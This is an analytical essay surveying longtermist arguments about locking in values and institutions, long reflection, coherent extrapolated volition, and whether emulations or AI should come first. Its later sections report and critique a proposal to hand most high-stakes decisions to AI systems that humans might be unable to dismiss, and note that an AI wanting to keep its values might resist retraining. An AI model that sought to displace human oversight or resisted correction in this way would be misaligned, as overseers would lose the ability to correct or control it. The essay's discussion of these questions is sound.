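Their strongest claim applies only if most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and arm it. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* objects that this premise is close to assuming world peace. The objection is a good reason to doubt that such an institution will be built by agreement soon, but it is weaker against the claim about feasibility. Finnveden and colleagues also suggest that AGI might make agreement easier. Rivals often refuse a compromise because neither can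 trust the other to keep it. If they could design an AI system to pursue the agreed terms and give it the means to enforce them, neither would have to trust the other.

### Mechanisms that could make power and values last

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that AI-enforced institutions are one of several developments that could make early choices last. He thinks a single country could enforce its constitution within its borders, and that this would affect the long run if the country kept a share of world power. Two countries could also agree on a treaty that their soldiers and police, by then all machines, would always obey. Each country would need to inspect the other's machines to confirm this, which nobody can yet do reliably.

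Immortality could have a similar effect without any constitution. Death has always limited how long one person's values can dominate. MacAskill suggests that if Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the army and the police with copies of himself. This probably overstates how well the copies would cooperate. Finnveden and colleagues point out that people are partly selfish, so each copy might pursue its own happiness and come into conflict with the others.

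Even rulers who died could design the beings who came after them. MacAskill thinks a future dictator might not need secret police, because the citizens would be designed to approve of the regime from the start. The danger exists even without dictators. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If morality advances in the same way, well-meaning parents who gave their children exactly their own moral views could end that progress.

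People might also make their own beliefs permanent. A religious believer could choose to become incapable of doubt, and members of a political movement might feel pressure to do the same to prove their loyalty. Someone who chose to want to obey a certain teacher, and to keep wanting to, would have no reason to reverse the change. Such changes would matter for the long run mainly if the people who made them also held power for a very long time.

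Other developments would remove sources of disruption. At technological maturity, no new invention could overturn the existing order. Concentrated power would end foreign competition, and a dictator could avoid hearing opposing arguments. MacAskill adds that people who seize absolute power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, so the values that last might be unusually bad.

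Many powers could last side by side under defence dominance, where holding a star system takes far fewer resources than seizing one. Whoever first acquired a system could then keep it indefinitely, so the method of sharing out the stars would have enormous consequences. A rule of "finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. Settlement could begin soon after AI accelerated industry. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it.

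He expects these mechanisms and others to reduce the variance in the future's value by about a third this century, mostly through events other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. In the earlier example of two equally likely end states worth 100 and 20, each lies 40 points from the average, so the variance is 40², or 1,600. The expected variance would fall by a third if there were a one-in-three chance that this century settled which state civilisation would reach, and the odds otherwise stayed even. It would fall by about the same amount if events were certain to make one state 79 per cent likely, and each state were equally likely to be the favoured one.

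MacAskill's figure is a judgement, not the result of a model, and someone who accepted all his mechanisms could reasonably choose a much lower number. It also measures how much would become settled, whether on purpose or by accident, so a war that happened to leave one side in charge would reduce the variance just as much as a treaty.

### Lock-in escape velocity

Rulers' power might become permanent long before anyone could build a permanent institution. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can very probably keep power for ten years. In that time they develop the means to keep it for another twenty, and during those twenty they develop the means to keep it for another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

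Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If the risk is 10 per cent in every period, the chance of surviving *n* periods is 0.9*ⁿ*, which falls towards zero. If the risk is 10 per cent at first and halves in each later period, the chance of surviving forever is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81.

A falling risk isn't always enough for a design to last. If the risk is 10 per cent in the first period and falls to half its starting level in the second, a third in the third and so on, the chance of survival still falls towards zero, though very slowly.

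| Risk of losing power | Chance of surviving 10 periods | 100 periods | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in every period | 35% | 0.003% | 0 |
| 10% divided by the number of the period | 74% | 59% | 0 |
| 10%, halved each period | 81% | 81% | 81% |

The chance of surviving forever stays above zero only if the risks from all periods add up to a finite total. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves each period, the total is 20 per cent. If the initial risk is instead divided by the number of the period (by two in the second, by three in the third), the total grows without limit.

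In MacAskill's example, the periods also become longer. Seventeen periods that start at ten years and double in length each time add up to about 1.3 million years. Even with a 10 per cent risk of losing power in each, the leaders would have a 17 per cent chance of keeping it throughout. A regime could therefore last for an extremely long time without reaching escape velocity.

Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could lower its risk of collapse by investing in stability gradually over centuries and learning from experience how to build more stable AI systems. It could also begin by protecting itself from violence and decide later what else to make permanent. But nobody has observed a regime whose risk of collapse kept halving, and one unforeseen invention could push the risk back up.

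### Keeping a goal when its concepts change

A perfect record of a goal is useful only if somebody can still tell what the goal means. Suppose an institution exists to preserve democracy, and uploaded minds then become able to copy themselves. If every copy has a vote, one person could win an election by making a million copies overnight. If all the copies of a person share one vote, beings with separate lives and opinions have no vote of their own. The founders may have left no view on this, because minds could not be copied in their time.

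Finnveden and colleagues regard such changes in concepts as an especially difficult form of drift. They propose waking many fresh copies of the original mind, explaining the situation to each one differently, and having them discuss it. If the copies reach different conclusions depending on the order in which they hear the arguments, something has probably gone wrong.

This works well against random mistakes but poorly against shared ones. If each of three judges has an independent 10 per cent chance of misunderstanding a case, the chance that most of them get it wrong is 2.8 per cent. If they are copies that always make the same mistake, the chance remains 10 per cent. Varying the explanations makes the copies less alike, but they would still share any blind spots the original mind had.

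To avoid drift, an institution could refuse to consider arguments that upset its judges and choose a safe option instead. It could even forbid philosophical research, or stop technological change completely so that no new kinds of cases arose. Finnveden and colleagues mention these possibilities without recommending them. An institution that stopped technological change too early might never leave Earth, and in that case it would end when the planet became uninhabitable.

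They also concede that everyone who thinks freely about ethics for long enough may reach much the same conclusions. In that case, the many different goals people might give institutions could last only in those that refused to investigate certain questions. The premise that a goal can survive changes of concepts is therefore most plausible for simple prohibitions and for institutions that stop learning, and much less certain for an institution that tries to keep a complicated goal while it continues to learn.

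### Holding distant settlements to a rule

In a single planetary system, supervisors could detect a change of goals within hours. The nearest star is more than four light-years away, so sending a message to a settlement there and getting a reply would take over eight years, and a message to a distant galaxy might take millions of years. Finnveden and colleagues think that settlements could still stay faithful to the founders if each expedition carried the same well-protected goals. Settlements that later met could resolve their differences using a procedure they had all carried from the start.

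A design is hard to preserve across many settlements. Suppose there were one around each of the Milky Way's roughly 200 billion stars. If each had only a one-in-a-billion chance of abandoning the original goals, about 200 would do so. They would hardly affect the value of the whole if they stayed where they were, but if they could conquer their neighbours, they might eventually replace everyone else, as the fastest settlers do in Hanson's model.

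Much therefore depends on whether defence takes fewer resources than attack in space. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) gives one reason to think it does. Launch machinery at home can accelerate an invasion ship, but the ship has to slow down at its destination with fuel it has carried all the way, while the defenders are already there. If the ship travels at 10 per cent of the speed of light and its exhaust moves at 3 per cent, the rocket equation requires it to set out with about 28 tonnes for every tonne that arrives.

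A missile doesn't need to slow down, however, so this argument applies only to conquest, not destruction. A power that could destroy a settlement might force it to obey without landing. *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, an unsigned web page, summarises a broader case for the defence, in which settlers scatter into billions of moving habitats that an enemy in another galaxy would struggle to hit. It argues that lasers couldn't stay focused over such distances, because every beam spreads as it travels. A beam of infrared light from a one-kilometre mirror would be nearly 400 times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun when it reached the Andromeda galaxy. But the same beam would be less than 100,000 kilometres wide at the nearest star. So neighbouring star systems, which are what MacAskill's mechanism is about, might not be safe from one another even if galaxies are.

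Defence dominance would also protect rebels. If nobody can easily conquer a star system, settlements loyal to the founders can't force a disloyal one to obey. Defence dominance would preserve the original division of the stars among different groups, but it wouldn't help anyone impose a single rule on those groups after they had left. A founder who wanted a single rule would have to build it into every expedition before departure and prevent anyone else from setting out first.

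Alien civilisations are the main threat that no founder could control. Finnveden and colleagues cite models suggesting that people probably won't see one for billions of years. They also cite a prediction that in about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will leave only the nearest few dozen galaxies within reach. A civilisation that controlled its own group of galaxies by then would have no outsiders to fear.

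### How much past change proves

No government has lasted ten thousand years, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that governments have fallen for particular reasons, some of which could disappear. Foreign enemies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years and the Aztec empire after about a century, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. Soldiers have often joined a coup or let one succeed, which reliably loyal machines wouldn't do. New technology has changed what people value, but there would be no new technology after technological maturity.

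Ending ageing is a more doubtful way to make a regime last. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that the death of leaders was by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing the average dictator would hold power for only about four more years. If Sandberg is right, removing one cause of change mostly leaves more time for the others to take effect, and a lasting regime would have to remove nearly all of them at once.

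Past change is therefore good evidence about institutions staffed by mortal people who face rivals, and much weaker evidence about institutions that no longer have either feature. But past upheavals have also often had new causes. A list of the reasons past governments fell can't include dangers that nobody has yet encountered, and a period of rapid invention would probably produce several.

Finnveden and colleagues add an argument that reverses the one about washing out, since it implies that a permanent outcome becomes more likely over time. If there is a fixed chance each year that society enters a state it will never leave, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. With a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year, the probability of entering one within 5,000 years is over 99 per cent. The argument requires only that such states exist and remain within reach. It doesn't show that anyone will choose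 which one society enters.

### Foresight and coordination

*The Choice Transition*, an essay on the forces that shape history, addresses whether anyone will choose the long-run outcome. It defines "deliberate steering" as efforts to fulfill large-scale preferences with enough foresight to anticipate how future forces will interact. People can already steer on a smaller scale, as when they eradicated smallpox. But nobody in the 1870s chose a world with nuclear weapons and climate change for their great-great-grandchildren. The "choice transition" is the process by which deliberate steering becomes strong enough to control which new forces arise, and so to keep its own influence.

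For this to happen, a sufficiently powerful agent or coalition would have to understand how new forces emerge, care about the distant future, and be able to coordinate its actions. According to the essay, the world currently falls far short on all three. These conditions show a gap in the case for lasting institutions, because a government with perfect error correction and loyal machines could still preserve a rule whose effects it had badly misjudged.

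Many groups with different aims could steer without a single ruler if they noticed dangerous developments early and agreed on how to prevent them. The essay describes steering as compatible with a well-informed liberal democracy. This makes it less restrictive than Bostrom's singleton. It is close to what Assadi calls strong multilateral coordination, with foresight added.

AI could improve foresight and coordination. Better forecasting might show people where their choices lead. AI representatives could negotiate many more agreements than human officials can. Two sides could also let temporary AI systems bargain using secret information, then delete the systems so the secrets don't leak. But AI could make the long-run outcome harder to steer if it strengthened the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues say companies face. Even so, according to the essay, some agent or group will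 very likely gain control eventually, though not necessarily a human one.

One reader of the essay replied that this underestimates the difficulty, because deliberate steering would have to control all competition, in every respect, forever. That claim is too strong, since a steering coalition would need to restrain only the kinds of competition that might displace it, and could ignore rivalry between chess clubs or bakeries. The reader also argued, in a point that is harder to answer, that learning may itself require people or machines to try out different ideas and keep the ones that work, so any institution that is still trying to improve has to allow variation and selection internally.

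## Fixing an end state or fixing a procedure

An institution that could preserve a goal for a million years would preserve a mistaken goal just as well. Anyone who doubts their own judgement might therefore choose only the procedure by which later and perhaps wiser beings will choose the end state.

### Blueprints and repairs

Popper drew a similar distinction in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He favored piecemeal engineering, which tackles one known evil at a time, over utopian engineering, whose planners judge each practical step by whether it brings their ideal society closer.

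Popper thought a government that rebuilt everything at once would learn little from failure, because it couldn't tell which change had caused which result. The work would also take longer than a lifetime, and if the next generation had a different ideal, the first generation's sacrifices would achieve nothing. He also knew of no rational way to settle disagreements about the ideal, so he expected planners to use force. People can usually agree that a famine is terrible, even if they could never agree on a perfect society.

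He also wanted to replace the old question of who should rule with that of how to stop bad rulers from doing too much damage. He proposed institutions that fix a procedure for citizens to dismiss a government without bloodshed but leave the policies open.

Piecemeal reform is less useful for decisions that people can make only once, such as how to divide up the stars if nobody could later take them by force. Some philosophers would postpone these decisions, while others would leave them to idealised versions of the people affected.

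### What the procedures already settle

The long reflection is a proposed period in which civilisation, already safe from extinction, puts off irreversible projects such as settling other stars while it works out what is valuable. Toby Ord has suggested that it might last centuries or more, and MacAskill a million years. In an interview reproduced in *Quotes about the long reflection*, MacAskill presents it as a goal that people with very different values could support.

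Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed coherent extrapolated volition in 2004. Under this proposal, a powerful AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown closer together and were more like the people they wish they were. It would then act where those wishes agreed. If these idealised people all wanted to end factory farming but disagreed about religion, the AI would end factory farming and leave religion alone.

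| Procedure | What it leaves open | What it already fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Long reflection | What is valuable, and what to do with the resources of space | Safety comes before expansion; somebody enforces the delay everywhere; somebody decides who takes part and when it ends |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | What idealised people would want | Whose wishes count; which changes to a person count as improvements; how much agreement is enough; a machine carries out the result |

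Some of the choices a procedure fixes in advance could matter as much as those it leaves open. Yudkowsky's proposal starts from the people alive at the time, so chickens would count only if idealised versions of those people cared about chickens.

Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, and Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, object that making civilisation safe enough to reflect might require irreversible decisions about world government, settling space or enhancing human minds. The reflection was supposed to make those decisions. The encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* suggests that reducing risk and keeping options open may conflict throughout, so nobody could finish one before starting the other. This seems the most serious difficulty, because a government strong enough to stop every departing spaceship would already have settled much of the question of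 who rules.

The reflection might also go badly. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* warns that restricting physical progress could make people less rational and less able to make moral progress. *The Long (Self-)Correction*, however, argues that humans are bad at philosophy and don't realise how bad, so they need a long process of improvement before they build very powerful technology, and even that may fail.

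MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, proposes the more general idea of a "viatopia", a society that can guide itself towards a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. It would probably face very little existential risk, let many moral views flourish, keep many futures open and make major decisions thoughtfully. He thinks committing today to one vision of the future would be a great mistake. But a viatopia would have to restrain anyone who wanted only their own religion to survive, so it isn't neutral either.

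### Would different starting points lead to the same place?

Suppose two groups with different moral views could each reflect for ten thousand years. If both would reach the same conclusions, it wouldn't matter much which group was in charge. If each would end with a more refined version of its original view, choosing the group would amount to choosing the end state in advance. In an intermediate case, the groups would reach different conclusions, but each could happily live with the other's. A procedure of reflection is valuable to people who can't control it only if it would lead different groups to similar ends or to ends they could accept.

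Moral realists think there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion. This gives them one reason to expect agreement, since careful moral thinkers might discover the same truths, just as mathematicians trained in different countries arrive at the same theorems. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, thinks the strongest objection to realism is that it doesn't explain how anyone could know these facts, though he notes that mathematics raises a similar puzzle. People would also have to act on what they discovered, and many people who decide that eating meat is wrong continue to eat it.

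Subjectivists, who think values depend on what people care about, can expect agreement for a different reason. Humans have similar brains and needs, so they might come to care about similar things if they thought for long enough. *Tales from the Drift Wars*, by the game designer Lantz, paraphrases a conversation with Hanson in which the AI researcher Katja Grace defends something like this. She suggests that core values, such as experiencing happiness, have changed little while people's other values have changed a lot.

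Hanson replies by asking how general these core values are. Someone might not mind losing a favourite song if hip hop survived, or losing hip hop if music survived, or even losing music if people still enjoyed something complex that took skill. He sees no principle for deciding where to stop. So two people could agree that enjoyment matters and still want worlds with almost nothing else in common. Carlsmith also points out that young children don't yet have settled values for reflection to uncover, and that adults are partly unformed too. For them, the choice of procedure would help create the values that the procedure was supposed to find.

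Another possibility is that people mostly share values already and disagree about facts. Aristotle defended slavery partly because he believed some people were naturally unable to govern themselves. He might have changed his mind if someone had shown him he was wrong. In another of the conversations, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz similarly suggests that people who worshipped Apollo for practical benefits would presumably have stopped if they had learned there were none. Hanson answers that most people don't hold their attitudes to marriage, family and war for practical reasons, and that changing circumstances have altered values far more than arguments have.

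Better information would surely resolve many disputes, but some would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose the same resources could support either 10 people with a welfare of 10 each or 1,000 people with a welfare of 1 each. Totalists add up everyone's welfare, so they value the small population at 100 and the large one at 1,000. Supporters of a critical level count only welfare above some threshold and subtract any shortfall. With a threshold of 2, they value the small population at 80 and the large one at −1,000. No further fact about the two populations would settle which method to use.

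### How small is the target?

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse compare reaching an excellent future to sailing to an uninhabited island. The voyage is easier if the island is large and close, if the ship navigates well, or if the crew can send out smaller boats. Their chapter on the island's size, *No Easy Eutopia*, defines the best feasible future as the one humanity would reach if things went better than in 99.99 per cent of cases. A "eutopia" has at least 90 per cent of that future's value, and a "mostly-great" future has at least half.

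They argue that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. A society could be rich, peaceful and free by present standards and still lose most of that value through one serious mistake, such as mistreating digital minds that greatly outnumbered everyone else. The argument is strongest if the value of the future is like a product of several factors, because one low factor then makes the whole product low. The table assumes, only for illustration, that the factors are independent and that each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

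| Number of factors multiplied | Average value | Chance of at least 50% | Chance of at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 15% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 3.3% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.08% | 1 in 10 million |

If value were instead the average of the factors, the chance of reaching at least 50 per cent would stay at one in two, however many factors there were. A reader can also reject the argument by holding that a comfortable, just society on Earth would already achieve nearly everything worth having. Much of the chapter is therefore about which moral views are "fussy", meaning hard to satisfy.

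MacAskill puts the chance of surviving this century at over 80 per cent, but expects a surviving civilisation to achieve less than 10 per cent of what it could. If the figures were exactly 80 and 10 per cent, removing all risk to survival would add 2 per cent of the best feasible value (0.2 × 0.1). Making every future in which civilisation survives as good as possible would add 72 per cent (0.8 × 0.9), or 36 times as much. He regards the difficulty of improving those futures as the strongest objection to working on them.

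It would matter less that few possible futures are very good if nearly everyone aimed for one of them. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this is unlikely. Moral agreement so far is weak evidence that people will converge, because they have needed one another's cooperation and have made choices only in a narrow range of circumstances. If there are moral facts, the correct view might be so strange that people who learned it would not want to follow it. If there aren't, people who start with different values have little reason to end with the same ones. Someone might also seize power before people have finished reflecting on their values. Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade between groups with different values could still achieve some of the potential value.

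The point about motivation is weaker than the one about different starting values. People who could redesign their own minds might choose to care about what they had learned, as some people now take medicine to help them keep a resolution. But they would first have to want to care, and a person who found the correct morality repellent might not.

### Three charters

MacAskill includes "explicitly temporary commitments" among the ways to keep options open. An example shows what an expiry date can and can't do. Suppose humans and uploaded minds start a settlement under a charter with two rules: nobody may copy a mind without its consent, and only beings with biological bodies may vote. Suppose the copying rule is right and the voting rule is wrong.

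A labour shortage begins in year 20, and for four years 60 per cent of voters want to allow forced copying. Voters also slowly turn against the exclusion of uploaded minds, with a majority opposed by year 25 and two-thirds by year 60.

| Charter | Forced copying | Exclusion of uploaded minds |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can ever amend it | Remains banned | Lasts as long as the charter |
| Two-thirds of voters can amend it | Remains banned | Ends in year 60 |
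| It expires after 30 years, and a majority writes the next one | Remains banned, because the shortage is over | Ends in year 30 |

The charter that nobody can amend prevents later generations from making the founders' good rules worse, but it also preserves all the founders' mistakes. It best suits a few simple prohibitions that the founders have strong reasons to trust. The supermajority charter protects good rules from short-lived enthusiasms, but in this case it also keeps a bad rule for 35 years after most voters have rejected it. It could keep the rule much longer if voters benefited from excluding everyone else.

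The charter that expires does best in this example partly through luck. If the shortage had begun in year 28, voters would have written forced copying into the next charter for another 30 years. Each renewal also lets a faction try to make its own rules permanent. If there were a 10 per cent chance of this happening at each renewal, it would probably happen within ten renewals.

The United States Constitution prevented Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and it barred any amendment of that clause until the same year. Congress banned the trade from 1 January 1808, the first day it could. The compromise didn't protect the trade forever, but ships brought tens of thousands more people into American slavery while the protection lasted. Article V, which contains the bar on amendment, also prevents any state from losing its equal vote in the Senate without its consent,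 and that provision has no expiry date.

No charter can leave everything open. If two-thirds of voters can change any rule, they can vote to forbid all future changes. Founders who want to prevent that have to make the amendment procedure itself unamendable. They also have to decide how to measure time, because uploaded minds running a thousand times faster than a brain would experience 30,000 years in a 30-year term.

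### Shaping the people who will decide

A founder who could design later voters would have little need to restrict their votes. C. S. Lewis objected to this kind of power in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), which Carlsmith discusses at length. Lewis argued that humanity's power over nature is really some people's power over others, especially earlier generations' power over later ones. He imagined one generation mastering human nature completely, so that a few hundred "conditioners" would decide the values of everyone after them. Those later people would be weaker than their ancestors, whatever machines they owned.

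Lewis accepted traditional moral education because he thought teachers and pupils were both bound by an objective morality, which he called the Tao. He compared such teachers to grown birds teaching young birds to fly. The conditioners would regard conscience as something to manufacture, so they would be more like a poultry-keeper, who raises birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. He concluded that without belief in objective value, all rule would be tyranny.

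Handing the decision to a procedure doesn't avoid this objection. Carlsmith points out that the programmers who would set up coherent extrapolated volition look a lot like Lewis's conditioners. Even a perfectly democratic process of reflection would let a small number of people now influence an enormous number later.

He still thinks Lewis is wrong to call all such influence tyranny. Even if the absence of objective morality would be frightening, that is no reason to believe in it. By Lewis's standard, a father without the Tao would also be a tyrant for teaching his son to share. And Lewis overlooks the difference between changing someone's values and affecting who comes into existence. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who cares only about making paperclips. If someone diverts it to a button that creates Bob, who loves joy, they have affected who exists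 without changing Alice's values.

Carlsmith also does not think Bob would be unfree. Bob can deliberate as long as he likes and then act on his own reasons, even if his creator predicted his choice. Someone who learned today that a powerful being had arranged their birth to give them their present goals would be as able to leave their job as they were yesterday.

The reply is persuasive about freedom, but it doesn't show that creating Bob was a good idea. Almost anyone is glad to have the values they were created with. If a dictator filled the world with happy, loyal copies of himself, they would be glad too, and Carlsmith accepts that this would be tyranny. He also accepts that the distinction between creating and altering may not justify current AI training, which repeatedly adjusts an existing system. If such a system had interests and wanted to keep its values, training could resemble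 brainwashing. He would allow forcible changes to stop a mind from committing murder, but he is much more reluctant to allow them to make a peaceful mind more like ours.

### Shared values or shared law

Hanson thinks people worry too much about machines' values in particular. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he assumes that human cultures can vary enormously, that they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If these assumptions hold, our descendants would soon have values very different from ours even if nobody built another AI.

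In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), Hanson adds that machines will be descendants too, since people are giving them human culture, including laughter, friendship, law and art. He compares hostility to them with a ban on leaving Earth, adopted in case people born in space came to outnumber those on Earth. The comparison assumes that machines will inherit human culture, and his summary of the opposing case in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* gives a reason to doubt this. Someone who saw how evolution shaped humans could not easily have predicted that they would like ice cream or sex with contraception, and a machine's training may be an equally poor guide to what it will want once it is much more powerful.

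Carlsmith replies that if values would otherwise drift until the future was worthless to us, anyone who cares about the future has a reason to steer more. Hanson observes that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make us more Greek. But beings who loved suffering would be equally glad we hadn't interfered with them. Carlsmith thinks a better test is whether the Greeks would be glad after reflection. If reason played little part in the change, as Hanson claims, they might be horrified. Commenters in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* conclude that the disagreement is about values, because Hanson isn't trying to make the future good by present standards.

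Hanson proposes caring more about law than about values. *Prefer Law to Values* argues that someone forced to emigrate would look for a country where they could prosper and be safe from theft and violence, and would be unlikely to consult a survey of the inhabitants' values. Similarly, humans living among far more capable machines could retire on their investments if the machines respected property. Hanson thinks humans would be safer if the machines used the same law among themselves, because breaking it to rob humans would then endanger the machines' arrangements with one another. He clarifies in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that he thinks values make some difference.

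One reply, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, compares gaining from trade with the world economy to having a world economy that wanted above all to please you. Shared values would be worth far more than trade, if anyone could arrange them. Carlsmith's objection is more damaging to Hanson's plan as a fallback. He doubts that legal incentives would keep protecting humans once machines held most of the military and economic power. One of his readers answers that machines may not form a single bloc, just as clever people don't unite against everyone else. But even divided machines could amend a law if none of them still gained from protecting humans.

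### Handing the decision to machines

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes the opposite proposal in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post for Forethought's newsletter. It argues that people should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions. These systems would think carefully about ethics and change their minds when they found good reasons, rather than preserve present human values. They would pursue what is objectively best, if anything is. If nothing is, they would act on a compromise between the views people would reach after ideal reflection, giving each view influence in proportion to its number of supporters.

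The case for letting machines decide is partly that they could become wiser, kinder and faster than any human decision-maker. It also relies on the claim that few possible futures come close to the best one. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a good compromise would achieve less than a tenth of the value of the best world, and that an unguided future would achieve less than a tenth of that. Past societies all made terrible moral mistakes, and ours probably does too. Advice from machines wouldn't be enough, because people would ignore it when they disliked it.

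The proposal would require strong evidence that the systems had no hidden aims. They would also need stable preferences, great skill at philosophy and a willingness to revise their values, and they would first have to prove themselves on smaller decisions, such as running a company. It is hard to see how anyone could verify their skill at philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog suggests surveying professional philosophers but also expects good systems to hold some moral views that no human holds. A philosopher faced with such a view might not be able to tell whether it was a discovery or a mistake. The essay compares a human veto to letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen at chess, but Carlsen's skill can be verified because the rules of chess determine who wins.

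To prevent one company from taking control, governments could require several companies' systems to agree on a plan. This would guard against a single developer's bias, though systems trained on mostly the same human writing might share the same errors.

Bentham's Bulldog also considers the objection that humans would lose their say, and replies that digital minds might vastly outnumber humans and deserve votes of their own, that humans could keep control of the Solar System, and that voters already hand decisions to representatives. But the feature Popper valued most is that voters can dismiss their representatives, and they might be unable to dismiss a superintelligence.

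The essay partly accepts this. It recommends that humans be able to reverse any early handoff through a legal process such as a constitutional convention. Yet it also says that giving power to machines first isn't obviously riskier than keeping it in human hands first. The two seem quite different, because humans who keep power can still hand it over later, whereas humans who have given it up could get it back only if the machines running the courts and the police obeyed the order to return it.

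## Influence through the kind of transition

The risk of handing decisions to successors depends partly on what those successors are. An uploaded person, a genetically altered child and a language model that has learned to run a company would start with different motives and answer to different people. If such differences last, people could improve the odds of a good long-run outcome by influencing which kind of successor comes first.

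### Four routes

Biological enhancement changes a human body or brain with drugs, embryo selection or gene editing. An enhanced child would still have almost everything else that makes people human, including a long childhood among other people. Nobody could copy an enhanced adult, and each new round of changes to embryos would take a human generation.

Whole brain emulation runs a copy of a particular brain on a computer. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of a brain's behaviour, from a simulation, which need only reproduce the behaviour. For example, a language model trained on a woman's diary could imitate her style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory she had never written down, it would probably invent one. An emulation of her would either have the memory or say that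 it didn't. An accurate emulation would therefore reproduce the whole person, including her faults.

Developers can also build artificial intelligence from scratch or, as they mostly do now, train it. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) write that today's systems inherit none of our hormones or evolved instincts, only a map of what people have written, drawn, coded and measured. These systems are roughly like the diary model, but trained on the records of all humanity.

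Finally, people could connect themselves to machines through implants. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) describes a proposal in which a connected AI would carry out a person's wishes. The combination would keep a living person's motives, but it could act only as fast as that person thought, so an AI not connected to a person would be faster.

| Route | What successors inherit | Who controls the start | Copying and altering |
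|---|---|---|---|
| Biological enhancement | A human body, brain and upbringing, with some changes | Parents, doctors and regulators | No copying; changes to embryos take a generation |
| Whole brain emulation | One person's memories, motives and faults, if the copy is accurate | Whoever pays for the scan and owns the computer | Copying takes minutes; editing is easy to try and hard to get right |
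| Artificial intelligence | What developers build in, and what the system learns from human records | The developer | Copying is easy and retraining is routine |
| Joining humans with machines | A living person's motives and a machine's abilities | The user, the surgeon and the device maker | Owners can copy the machine but not the person |

### Choosing what comes first

Differential technological development is the strategy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom, but the idea is much older. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives the example of the Mohists, a school of thinkers in ancient China who spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make attacking other states impractical.

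In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that it matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances, even if, as he conjectures, somebody will eventually build every important technology that is possible. *Differential technological development*, an introduction, quotes his remark that scientists often object to cuts in their funding by saying the technology will be built anyway, but almost never make that objection to increases.

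The order in which technologies arrive matters most when one would make another safer but not the reverse. In 2002 Bostrom preferred superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology. A superintelligence could shorten the dangerous period between the first self-copying nanomachines and an adequate defence against them, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

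### One dangerous transition or two

Chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* applies this reasoning to emulation and AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's guide to part of the chapter, lists three reasons to think emulation would be a safer start: people understand human minds better than artificial ones, emulations would inherit human values, and the change might be slower.

Bostrom has doubts about all three. Nobody knows how an emulation would behave after engineers had modified it. Humans often aren't very nice, and a copy accurate enough to do profitable work might not be accurate enough to keep the original's kindness. A slower change would leave more time to respond, but it would also make it more likely that several rivals ended up sharing power. One reader of the guide proposed learning from elephants, which don't hunt or make war, but another replied that elephants kill hundreds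 of people a year.

Emulation would also probably not be the last step. The structure of the brain limits what an emulation can become, so AI built from scratch would probably end up more powerful. A civilisation that started with emulations would face a second dangerous transition when somebody built that AI. If people built the AI first and survived, emulations might still follow, but they would be the weaker technology and add little danger.

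Some invented figures show how this could reverse the ranking. Suppose the arrival of emulation carries a 10 per cent risk of permanent disaster, and the later arrival of AI carries a 15 per cent risk if civilisation survives emulation. The chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, so the total risk is 23.5 per cent. Going straight to AI at a 20 per cent risk would be safer, although that step is more dangerous than either of the other two.

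With these figures, starting with emulation is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from AI from 20 per cent to below about 11 per cent. At that level, the chance of avoiding both risks is 0.9 × 0.889, or about 0.8, the same as the chance of avoiding the original AI risk alone. If emulation carried a risk of only 2 per cent, reducing the AI risk to about 18 per cent would be enough.

Eth thinks both risks would be low enough to make emulation the better start. He expects the first transition to be fairly safe because brains tolerate small errors and psychiatrists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies. He adds that none of the seven billion human-level minds then alive had taken over the world. This point is weak because none of those people could make a million copies of themselves. He expects the second transition to be safer because fast-thinking emulations of clever and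 ethical humans would design the AI.

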